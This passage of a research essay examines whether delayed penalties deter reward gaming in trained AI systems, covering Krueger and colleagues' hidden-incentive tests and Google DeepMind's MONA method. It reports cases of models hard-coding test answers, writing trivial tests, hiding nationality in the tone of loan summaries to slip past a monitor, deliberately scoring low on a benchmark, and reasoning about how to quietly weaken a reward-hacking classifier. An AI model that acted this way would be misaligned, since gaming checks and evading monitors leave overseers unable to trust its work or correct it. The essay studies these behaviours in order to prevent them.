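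The argument assumes that the agent has a predecessor that reasons very similarly, and that the agent values a choice for what it indicates as well as for what it causes. An agent that considers only the effects of its own action will press for the extra 1, because its predecessor's choice has already settled whether it gets the −10. An agent following causal decision theory chooses this way. Xu and Hubinger would like to build this limitation in. They propose looking for a "dumb decision theory" whose followers always defect against their own copies, and note that causal decision theory meets part of the specification.

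The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Let ρ be the probability that the predecessor pressed if the agent presses, minus the probability that the predecessor pressed if the agent refrains. Refraining is better when 10ρ > 1, so ρ only has to exceed 0.1. Ordinary clawbacks require a much stronger correlation. If gaming gains 0.4 over honest work and the expected penalty is 0.5, refraining is better when 0.5ρ > 0.4, so ρ has to exceed 0.8. Superrational restraint is therefore plausible mainly where the penalty is many times the gain.

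It is also doubtful that training would produce such an agent. A later commenter on the post argues that policy-gradient methods, which include REINFORCE, favour agents that defect in dilemmas of this kind, as long as they meet them in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay on models that pursue reward or something close to it, agrees on the theory but adds that it is fragile when agents give up almost nothing by cooperating. A slight regard for the other party, or a habit of accepting very good deals, is then enough to make them cooperate.

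### Uncertainty about the time step

Xu and Hubinger also consider a version in which pressing gives −10 at every time step after step 1,000, and the agent does not know which step it is in. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses. One that assigns probability *p* to being past step 1,000 expects an immediate reward of 1 − 10*p* from pressing. When *p* is above 10%, this is negative, and the agent refrains for the sake of its own current reward.

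If a press past step 1,000 lowers the reward at that same step, this works without the agent inferring anything about its earlier selves. If the press lowers the reward only at later steps, the agent again has to treat its earlier selves' presses as its own. In either case, the agent must have no clock and must think about which step it might be on.

The argument depends on a penalty that falls on a large share of the steps, but a clawback usually arrives once. In a hundred-step episode, an agent with no idea of the time would see a 1% chance of being at the step where the penalty lands, so even a penalty of 10 would not deter it from a gain of 1. A penalty that continues at every step after the audit would be closer to the example. But with a gain of 0.4 and an expected penalty of 0.5, the agent would have to be at least 80% sure it was already in the penalised stretch to be deterred.

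Uncertainty about identity can have a similar effect. In another of Xu and Hubinger's examples, Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Now suppose the game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions before paying out. A lone defector and a lone cooperator then each have an expected payoff of 0.5, the average of 2 and −1. Cooperating is better whatever the other player does, even for players who care only about their own payoff in the current game.

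The most exotic case has two buttons. The first ends the environment and gives the agent +1. The second gives the agent −1 and the agent of the previous episode +10. An agent might press the second button if it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether it should exist. This case isn't a practical basis for an audit, but it shows another way an agent with no concern for the future could end up increasing another episode's reward.

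### A prisoner's dilemma against the previous move

These arguments apply only to quite sophisticated agents. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that later losses can also influence learners that do not reason at all.

Krueger and colleagues were concerned about systems such as news recommenders. A recommender can predict clicks more accurately by becoming a better predictor or by changing its audience to be more predictable. The second method improves accuracy only later, so a myopic learner should never find it. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and revealed if the learner learns to act on it more often than it would by chance. They built a very small test to see which algorithms keep an incentive hidden.

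In the test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent is its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Previous move: defect** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Previous move: cooperate** | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting gives 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step. It also moves the agent to the upper row for the next step, where both actions give 1 less. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step, and constant defection earns −1/2. Defecting is therefore equivalent to gaining 1/2 now and facing a certain clawback of 1 one step later, so an agent with γ above 0.5 should cooperate.

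Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, which ought to make the agent defect. Like Xu and Hubinger, they wanted it to defect, so a learner passed their test by defecting and failed by cooperating more than half the time. The failures are encouraging for a developer with a clawback, because those learners often gave up a gain now and avoided a larger loss next time.

The agent had no observations or memory, and its policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. When trained with plain REINFORCE, it almost never learned to cooperate.

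The loss of 1 reaches the training software a step late, when it lowers the reward for whatever the agent does next. Suppose the agent currently defects 20% of the time. In 20% of cases its next action is another defection, and the missing reward pushes it away from defecting with a strength of 0.8. In the other 80% its next action is to cooperate, and the missing reward pushes it away from cooperating with a strength of 0.2. Multiplying each probability by its strength gives 0.16 in both cases, so on average the pushes cancel. This leaves the immediate difference of 1/2, which always favours defecting. Under a myopic objective, then, a clawback adds noise by penalising whichever action happens to coincide with it.

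Carlsmith questions whether this always holds. In a similar dilemma, an agent either takes 1 for itself or gives 10 to the next day's agent. An agent that starts the day with the 10 does much better than expected, and Carlsmith wonders whether the surplus could reinforce the habits that led to it. It cannot do so in an agent as simple as this one, because the surplus cancels just as the loss does. For other algorithms, Carlsmith would want to study the details before ruling the effect out.

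### An outer loop makes the later loss count

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. REINFORCE, still with γ = 0, updated each learner at every step. Every *T* steps, an outer loop ranked the learners by their reward on the last step, replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly changed the learning rates. When the population was large and *T* was small, the agents often learned to cooperate.

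The outer loop compares learners with one another, so the loss from an earlier defection does not cancel. On the last step, a learner that always cooperates gets 0, while one that always defects gets −1/2. The outer loop therefore copies cooperators, while the updates within each learner keep pushing towards defection. Cooperation is more likely to prevail when the outer loop acts at short intervals and when the population is large, since a large population is more likely to contain a few exceptional cooperators to copy.

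More surprisingly, the agents also cooperated when *T* was 1, where the outer loop's horizon was no longer than the inner loop's. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five agents that all cooperate and get 0. One of them switches to defecting and gets 1/2, the highest reward, so the outer loop copies it over a second agent. At the next step, the copy also gets 1/2 because the agent it replaced had last cooperated. The original defector gets −1/2 because its own last move was to defect. If we follow the table one step further, both defectors get −1/2, while the three cooperators still get 0. The outer loop then starts to copy cooperators over defectors, so defection keeps appearing but cannot take over.

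The outer loop can lead to cooperation through two mechanisms. It may count reward over a longer period, or it may respond to a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and is doing well because of it. To test the first mechanism alone, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised the total reward over the last *T* steps. This loop produced cooperation only when *T* was greater than 1.

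The effect also appears outside reinforcement learning. In a companion test, a predictor had to guess two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best guess for each was 0. But guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict at the next step by removing its randomness. Ordinary training kept the guesses near 0, but predictors trained with population-based training often gave up immediate accuracy for later accuracy.

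The result was less clear-cut in a toy news recommender with ten types of user. Users' interests shifted towards the articles it showed them, and they used the service more or less often depending on how much they liked those articles. Population-based training with 20 learners made the recommender accurate sooner and also made the interests and the mix of users change faster. This faster change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training was associated with less change than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners pick up the incentive. If the same is true of penalties, an outer loop that fails to deter gaming in weak systems might still deter it in capable ones.

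*Non-myopia stories* (2023) gives an example that is easier to relate to an audit. A hundred stamp-collecting agents train in parallel. Gradient descent updates each agent every 10 days, and every 50 days an outer loop copies the 50 best over the 50 worst. Suppose an agent gains stamps by gaming on day 5 and loses them on day 25. The update on day 10 includes only the gain. The ranking on day 50 also includes the loss if it uses each agent's total since the start. The outer loop therefore lengthens the horizon, but only to the next ranking. If an agent games on day 45 and loses the stamps on day 65, the outer loop copies its weights on day 50, before the loss.

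A comment on *Non-myopia stories* objects that selection like this would produce an agent that repeats whatever kinds of behaviour led to stamps in the past, not one that tries to maximise stamps over all time. The difference matters a good deal to anyone worried about deception, but very little to the designer of a clawback, who only needs agents to game less often and can get that from a habit that survived because it avoided penalties.

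Developers also act as an outer loop when they adjust the settings of a training run or choose among finished models. The search program that kept Codex's lookup table was an outer loop too, and it would have kept the real compiler if it had ranked programs by the hidden tests. A developer who waits for the audit before choosing among runs can let the result affect that choice, even when γ is 0 in every run.

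This exerts only weak pressure, though. Choosing one run out of 16 conveys at most four bits about what the audit found, whereas gradient descent adjusts the model at every update. Carlsmith likewise expects some outer loops to exert much less pressure than gradient descent, and treats researchers' trial and error as weak enough to set aside. Few developers of large models select as aggressively as the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' test, which could overwrite the parameters of a fifth of the population, sometimes at every step.

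### How Q-learning came to cooperate

An outer loop is not always necessary. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning on its own, again with γ = 0, to isolate the effect of correlation. A Q-learner estimates a value for each action, called its Q-value, and usually takes the action with the highest one. With γ = 0, the Q-value is the average reward the action has earned so far. The agent acted at random on 10% of steps so that it kept trying both actions.

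If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But the agent tends to repeat its last move. When it is in the habit of defecting, most of its defections follow another defection and earn −1/2, and when it is in the habit of cooperating, most of its cooperations follow another cooperation and earn 0. Each action's average therefore includes the effect of the move before it, and earlier defections lower the average for defecting.

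This can keep an agent cooperating for a long time. Each random defection during a cooperative spell earns 1/2 and slightly raises the Q-value of defecting. Once that value passes the Q-value of cooperating, the agent starts to defect. It earns 1/2 the first time and −1/2 each time after that, until the average drops and the agent cooperates again.

In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. Of 30 runs, including those five, 10 ended this way. In those runs both Q-values hovered around −0.07, which fits the explanation. Defecting averages −0.07 if about 43% of defections follow a cooperation, and cooperating averages −0.07 if about 7% of cooperations follow a defection. Since the agent switches equally often in each direction, it must cooperate about six times for every defection, or 86% of the time.

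To get cooperation, Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, for a reward of −1/2, and started it in the position that follows a cooperation. Without these, it always learned to defect. Once established, the cooperation lasted through runs of 50,000 steps, although they did not prove that it would last forever.

So a penalty can influence a learner that assigns it no weight, because the learner mistakes a correlation for an effect. Relying on this would be unwise, since it happened in a third of runs from a favourable start, with the penalty only one step after the defection. With a longer delay, the penalty would keep its influence only if the agent's spells of defecting outlasted the delay. Otherwise, the penalty would fall on cooperation in proportion to how often the agent cooperates, and the cancellation would return.

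### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues considered this cooperation a fault and proposed context swapping to remedy it. This method trains several learners on an equal number of copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates then lowers its own current reward to raise the next reward of the competitor that takes its place, so cooperating gives it no advantage in the outer loop.

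With context swapping, no Q-learner in the small tests cooperated most of the time. Cooperation fell nearly to the level of ordinary training, except under population-based training with 10 learners and an interval of one step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. Context swapping failed in the news recommender, where the users' interests and the mix of users changed about as much as they did without it. When population-based training was not used, swapping mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit that setting because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best recommendations in one are no longer the best in another.

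A careless clawback can have the same effect as context swapping. Suppose an audit takes three weeks, and developers then penalize whichever model fills the audited model's role. If the outer loop has replaced the audited model by then, the penalty lowers the score of its successor, which may have done nothing wrong. A penalty that lowers every candidate's score equally also fails to deter gaming, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. For an outer loop to deter gaming, developers have to keep each penalty on the record of the model that gamed and of its copies.

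### The episode that training actually covers

These experiments show why it is risky to infer a learner's horizon from its settings. Carlsmith distinguishes two senses of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, after which developers give a reward. The incentivised episode is the stretch of time after an action that training actively punishes the model for failing to optimise over.

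The two kinds of episode often coincide, because the environment usually resets between episodes and nothing carries over. Krueger and colleagues' test removes the reset. With plain REINFORCE, the incentivised episode is a single step, as the setting γ = 0 suggests. With population-based training, it is longer, even though γ and the reward for every move are the same.

Carlsmith gives an example in which a thousand agents each play 100 games of the video game StarCraft, learning as they go, and developers keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice an early game to do better in the last one would have an advantage, so the selection covers all 100 games, even though each game looks like an episode. Something similar happens on a much smaller scale when language models are pretrained. The model predicts one token at a time, but training also encourages it to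 compute things early in a text that will help with later tokens, so the relevant episode is longer than a single prediction.

A clawback counts only if it falls within the incentivised episode, and then only as much as the relevant part of the training process weights it. Carlsmith recommends examining that process closely to find out how far ahead its incentives extend, and then testing the answer by experiment. A developer could base the experiment on the button environment by offering a learner a small gain now with a known, larger loss after the supposed episode boundary, and seeing whether training makes the learner take the gain less often.

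Carlsmith's definition requires a consequence to happen before it influences an update. It leaves out training on predictions, in which a supervisor rewards an action immediately for its likely results. Such training can teach far-sighted behaviour within a short episode. *MONA* (2025) combines it with a deliberately myopic objective as a safety method.

In language-model training, even the intuitive episode can be hard to identify. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, and points out that this need not match a transcript, the record of a single session with the model. If developers train a model to do a task and then confess to any reward hacking, and they reward the confession separately, the task and the confession are different episodes even in the same transcript. Work from several transcripts can also form one episode if it leads to one shared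 reward. By this definition, a penalty for gaming that developers attach only to a later review session belongs to a different episode from the gaming.

### Tests on language models

Nobody seems to have published results from running Krueger and colleagues' test on a language model. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs*, a proposal by one of the test's creators, explains why the results would be hard to interpret. The test compares learning algorithms, and a pretrained language model is the output of one. The experimenter has to give the model the goal of maximising immediate reward. Describing the goal in a prompt is easy, but the result may depend heavily on the wording. Fine-tuning the model on the game with myopic reinforcement learning is more direct. According to the proposal, cooperation after such training would be fairly strong evidence that the model is malign.

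Even then, a model might cooperate because it is imitating people, who often cooperate. It might also recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data. Both problems would make it harder for a developer to tell whether a late penalty deters gaming. A model that turns down the gain in a short trial may only be acting as a decent person would, and weeks of training on a reward that favours gaming could erode that habit.

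*Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, 2025) trained a language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and afterwards it also behaved more selfishly in other tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. This suggests that a habit of taking the immediate gain can spread to tasks outside the training. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would have given weight to a later loss, because defecting against an opponent that always cooperates is the better choice at any horizon.

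The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they play only once, with or without reasoning switched on. It also cites work in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. These findings are evidence against the idea that superrationality will lead capable models to refrain from defecting. The evidence would be stronger if the models had believed they were playing against copies of themselves, since superrationality applies only to players who expect to think alike.

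*11 open empirical problems in reward-seeking*, a July 2026 post by researchers who worked on Højmark and colleagues' measurements of reward-seeking, describes the nearest thing to a button problem for a language model. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Kimi K2.5 on invented documents stating as fact that scoring too highly on a benchmark would lead its developers to make it unlearn what it knew. They wanted to see whether the model would give up a high score now to avoid the loss later. It sometimes scored low on purpose, and the scores alone would have looked like a response to a later penalty. But its written reasoning showed that it believed the unlearning had already happened and was trying to perform as badly as it thought it now should.

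The same post lists a related measurement as an open problem. Existing tests for reward-seeking cannot distinguish a model that tries to please the grader for its own sake from one that does so for a later purpose. The post suggests telling them apart by changing what a model believes will happen if it pleases or displeases the grader. This kind of experiment would also show whether the prospect of a penalty in a later episode affects the model's behavior.

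Until such experiments exist, we have only arguments about what training is likely to produce. According to *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, training is likely to discourage concern for later episodes when episodes affect one another. Suppose several copies of a model work on the same codebase and each earns a reward for its own part. A copy that helps the others at the expense of its own part earns a lower reward, so training makes that behaviour less common. The post notes that most current training keeps episodes separate and so lacks this pressure. Concern for later episodes could therefore survive, especially if the model learned from its pretraining data to treat all copies of a model as one individual.

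A model with that concern would have as much reason to interfere with a later audit as to avoid gaming that the audit might punish. The post mentions a model that researchers had trained to hack its rewards and then asked to write instructions for a classifier that detects reward hacking. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without being obvious, although the classifier would never examine the model's current episode. The post calls this weak evidence because the researchers had trained the model to hack rewards.

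## A training method that is short-sighted on purpose: MONA

A learner that gives weight to a later audit can respond by working honestly or by interfering with the audit. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) deliberately trains learners to give later audits no weight. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma, David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *MONA* in January 2025. They wanted to prevent gaming that overseers cannot detect and therefore cannot punish, so their method stops training from rewarding the earlier steps that set it up.

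### Gaming in one step and in several

In single-step gaming, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates it highly. In multi-step gaming, an agent earns a high return only by combining two or more actions. For example, it might disable a sensor and later do what the sensor would have detected.

Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step gaming more dangerous than single-step gaming. Early actions can weaken the checks on later ones, and a long series can take the agent into situations that people have never seen and cannot judge. Both are less likely with a single action, so overseers would have a better chance of catching gaming if training produced only the single-step kind.

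Depending on the set-up, a step could be a click, a chat reply, or an hour of work that the overseer scores as a whole. Codex ran many commands to build its lookup table for the compiler tests. Building the table would be multi-step gaming if developers treated each command as a step. If they scored the whole session at once, it would be single-step gaming, which MONA would not prevent.

### What the learner maximises

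Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow. MONA trains the action on

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i, a_i) = r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where *s* is the situation and *a* the action at step *i*. The term *r*<sup>*I*</sup> is the immediate reward. The term *r*<sup>*A*</sup> is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The rewards of later steps do not enter the sum. In practice, the training software cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward, and updates the model as usual.

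A myopic agent without approval would struggle with any task that needs preparation. For example, opening a restaurant's booking page achieves nothing by itself. Under MONA, an overseer can approve of this action because it is a clear step towards a booking. The agent can then learn a long plan one approved action at a time, provided that the overseer can see why each action helps. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a team of forecasters, and can take weeks to decide, but the approval must not depend on what the action led to.

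How well the agent performs depends on the approval it receives. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when the approval equals the return some expert could expect to earn from the next situation onwards, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as that expert. If the expert's policy is the best possible, so is the agent's.

Another of their theorems concerns control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it could raise the quantity that training maximises. To find these incentives, we can draw an arrow from every cause to each of its effects. An incentive exists wherever a path runs from the action, through that thing, to a reward included in the quantity. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next situation and, through it, every later one, and each situation affects an included reward, so the agent has an incentive to control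 every later situation and reward. Under MONA, the quantity includes only the immediate reward and the approval, so the paths end there.

A later audit and its penalty lie beyond that point, so the agent has no incentive to avoid the penalty or to hide evidence from the auditors. It does have an incentive to impress whoever judges the current action.

The theorem describes what training encourages, so a model could still engage in multi-step gaming for other reasons. In their *MONA* blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Rohin Shah mention a model that reasons about its own goals and takes a single action that commits its later selves to pursuing them. Training would not have rewarded the model for this, but might favour models that happen to think that way.

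### Two experiments with language models

The first experiment used a coding task called test-driven development. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of those tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. Because Gemini had already been trained so much on similar problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

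Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward for the code. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent scored higher than the MONA agent on self-written tests but lower on a separate set of good tests.

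Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lindner in June 2025, asked why MONA did not reward trivial tests as highly as thorough ones, since they were also correct. Lindner thought that the rating model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, as a human reviewer would, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried a rating based on correctness alone. Both methods used the same rater, so the rater cannot explain the difference between them. But cutting the link to later rewards only removes the pressure to write trivial tests. To get good tests, developers also need either a model that already tends to write them or an overseer that rates them at least slightly higher.

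In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Judging by whether income exceeded expenses gave the correct answer only 70% of the time. A monitor deducted up to 1 from the summary's reward if the summary alluded to nationality. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

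The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, and the monitor's deductions averaged less than 0.002. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, the agent's score fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, it described one Welsh applicant's finances favourably but stressed how little money an otherwise identical English applicant had left over. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

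In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more by mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still conveyed nationality through tone. The researchers suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training. The monitor therefore seems to have had little influence, and the summaries under MONA were probably honest because the reward for the decision did not reinforce them. Lindner told Filan that with stronger training, a MONA agent might still learn to pick up accidental traces of nationality in its own summaries.

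The researchers had to work hard to produce any gaming. They also built an auction in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but settled on competitive bidding, the same result as under MONA. These experiments are good evidence that MONA can block multi-step gaming where ordinary training produces it, but they provide little evidence of how often ordinary training does so.

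### Camera Dropbox: from failure to good behaviour to gaming

Each language-model task had only two steps. To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a grid of 16 squares on which an agent pushes two boxes. Each box pushed into a hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera is pointed at the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The developers want the agent to push in one box, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then get both boxes into the hole, for twice the reward.

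The researchers based approval on the expected performance, from each situation onwards, of a policy that pushes in only one box. Blocking the camera does not help such a policy, so blocking earns no extra approval. The researchers then varied the agent's horizon from 1 step, which is MONA, to 50 steps, which covers the whole episode and is ordinary reinforcement learning. With a horizon of *M* steps, only the next *M* rewards count, and the cut-off moves forward with the agent, unlike the end of an episode.

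With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of 1. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where gaming took few steps and eventually from every starting position.

The researchers also added random errors to the approval, to imitate an overseer who makes mistakes. With large errors, an agent with a very short horizon often failed the task altogether. A somewhat longer horizon produced the intended behaviour, and an even longer one produced gaming. Lindner told Filan that the good range was fairly wide, roughly 5 to 15 steps.

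The upper limit on the safe horizon depends on how many steps the agent needs to gain reward by blocking the camera, and errors in the approval hardly change that. The lower limit depends on how far the agent has to look ahead to make up for the overseer's mistakes, so it rises as the approval gets worse. A poor overseer therefore leaves a narrower range of safe horizons. Lindner was surprised at how little the errors hurt, but those errors were random. An overseer who consistently favoured the steps that set up gaming would be a bigger problem.

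Farquhar and colleagues also tested partly see-through boxes, with the agent needing one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before gaming appeared. Developers of a real system would not know how many steps the easiest form of gaming takes, so they would have to choose a cautiously short horizon.

The contrast also appeared when the researchers trained a neural network with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Ordinary training ended with gaming in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA ended with no gaming and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. These final figures are from *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which took them from the data the researchers released.

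In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started from a network that always gamed. Training with MONA removed the gaming in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. MONA can therefore remove gaming an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering it. A developer whose audit uncovered multi-step gaming could switch to MONA to remove it, without using the audit result in the training.

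### A medium horizon can be the worst one for a clawback

Camera Dropbox has no audit, but its results suggest what would happen with one. Suppose a gaming plan takes *n* steps, from the first preparatory action to the action that collects the reward, and a clawback arrives *k* steps after that. If the horizon is shorter than *n*, the preparation brings no extra reward, so training does not encourage it. If the horizon is longer than *k*, the return from the collecting action includes the clawback, and a large enough clawback can deter the agent. If the horizon is from *n* to *k*, training rewards the plan without counting the clawback.

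With a plan of 15 steps and an audit 100 steps later, every horizon from 15 to 100 has this problem. If a developer started with a horizon of 10 and lengthened it to make clawbacks count, they would first cause gaming, and would have to go past 100 to deter it. The problem disappears if the audit is quick enough that *k* is smaller than *n*. Gaming is therefore harder to deal with when plans take fewer steps and audits take longer.

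Lindner described to Filan a small decision problem with the same pattern. One path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, for a total of 91, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100, for a total of −91. An agent with a horizon of one step picks the first path, and so does an agent that counts all three rewards. An agent with a horizon of two steps compares −9 with 9 and picks the second path. If we read the 10 as the proceeds of gaming and the −100 as the clawback, the two-step agent counts the proceeds but not the clawback.

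In single-step gaming, *n* is 1, so no horizon is short enough to prevent it. MONA still rewards it in full and, like any myopic objective, gives no weight to a clawback or an escrowed payment that arrives at a later step.

Single-step gaming did appear in the coding experiment. Some agents wrote code that checked for each test input in turn and returned the expected answer, like Codex's lookup table. The penalty for long code outweighed the reward gained this way. For instance, special cases that added 300 characters would lower the reward by 0.6, out of a maximum of 1 for passing every test. The penalty worked because it was part of the reward for the same action.

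Lindner pointed out to Filan that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots on people's preferences, is already close to MONA, because developers typically optimise one response at a time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that models trained this way still learn to game the reward model that scores their responses, for example by stacking several questions in one reply. Models trained on whole conversations also gamed it, using some of the same tricks.

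Farquhar and colleagues argue in *MONA* that developers should make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. When steps are smaller, more forms of gaming take several steps, and MONA removes the incentive for multi-step gaming. But smaller steps also require more approvals and give the agent less freedom to find a good approach. Lindner's rule of thumb is to choose the largest step within which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo.

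### Which late audits could count as approval?

Developers could try to get around the short horizon by retroactively adding the audit's verdict to the reward for the original action. But many audits judge outcomes, and approval based on outcomes can bring back multi-step gaming.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with the loan applications. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed, and let it make the decision. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, and the agent had no incentive to cooperate with its later self. But it could earn more reward by influencing the frozen copy, and it again learned to convey nationality through tone.

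How much the approval depends on outcomes is a matter of degree. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce it, listed here roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer decides on approval | What limits it or goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out. |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The overseer has to understand why the action helps. |
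| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward from gaming and not mention the gaming. |
| Finishes the task themselves, for real or in a simulator, and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing the gaming. |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | The incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. |
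| Lets the agent finish for real and uses the result | This is ordinary reinforcement learning. |

On this scale, the speed of an audit does not matter. Specialists could spend three weeks examining whether the agent's tests covered the problem. Their verdict could still safely count as approval as long as they did not see how the agent's code later scored, because they would be judging the action itself.

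An audit of whether loans were repaid would be unsafe to use as approval for the summaries. In the experiment, hidden signals about nationality lead to better decisions, so the audit would reward summaries that contain them. Using the audit only for deductions would not help, because a summary that led to a better repayment record would avoid a deduction, and training would therefore favour it. Training would also favour any early action that helps later gaming get past the auditors.

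The reason to use MONA is that the developer doesn't trust the final score. An outcome audit that no action could fool would be harmless to use, but a developer who had one would have little need for MONA. The more an agent can do between an action and the audit to make the outcome look good, the less safe it is to reward that action based on the audit.

MONA still allows some checks on results. Hidden tests can score the code-writing step even if they run weeks later, because the agent doesn't change the code in the meantime. These tests could deter hard-coded answers, but the developers would have to keep the score out of the reward for the earlier test-writing step. In a reply below the *MONA* blog post, the team also recommends showing overseers of computer-using agents the immediate result of each action, so that they can notice a click on the wrong link without following the whole plan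 to its end.

Keeping overseers away from actual outcomes may not be enough if they imagine the outcomes instead. Filan raised this objection, drawing on an earlier argument by the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines how the book will continue, expects it to sell well, and approves the paragraph, without realising that the book will sell because it is skilful propaganda. The problem arises when an overseer correctly predicts a good result but not the bad way it will come about. An overseer who foresees nothing, or everything, is safe here.

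Lindner agreed that approval of this kind would reward steps that set up gaming, but thought such overseers would be rare, except perhaps where a prediction market provides the forecast. For a late audit, this suggests asking reviewers to judge whether each action makes sense as part of the task, rather than to predict the project's final score.

### The cost in performance

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training because it does not maximise total reward. It also rules out good plans that overseers cannot understand. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would not have approved of it, so MONA would probably not have taught it.

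Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought the example less damaging than it seems, because strong players took the move seriously once they saw it. Filan proposed training a Go program using a good amateur's judgement of positions as the approval signal, then measuring how far the program surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, and expected MONA to produce agents well beyond human level because people can recognise good ideas they could not have had themselves. For example, Lindner finds it much easier to evaluate a research proposal than to come up with one. The Go experiment would help settle the question, but nobody seems to have reported running it.

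Commenters on the *MONA* blog post asked whether agents would learn to take actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. The team replied that an overseer who mistakenly approved of opening a restaurant's menu could still approve of going back and opening the booking page, so they expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. Another commenter asked whether the overseer might as well choose the actions itself. The team answered that MONA had improved the agents' true performance in both language-model experiments, and the overseer only had to rate individual steps, which is easier than doing the whole task.

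Another commenter asked why companies were not already using MONA if it worked. The team answered in early 2025 that there was little serious gaming, and hardly any that took several steps, so MONA was not yet worth its drawbacks. They recommended monitoring and fixing individual problems first. That answer looks weaker after the two-month exploit by OpenAI models that Rogero recounts. Monitoring can also backfire if developers train against it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to compress malicious code so that a scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, so the agent would have no reason to learn it.

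Byrnes (2025), in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, rejects MONA mainly because it would limit capability too much. Byrnes also doubts that short-term training reliably produces only short-term desires, and gives the example of a ten-year-old child with a thirty-year career plan. An AI system with long-term desires might try to evade even an audit that had never affected its training. A commenter who favours MONA replied that this argument supports only the claim that long-term desires might arise, not that MONA is doomed. Byrnes agreed, and edited the post to make clear that this concern is secondary.

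### Follow-up work

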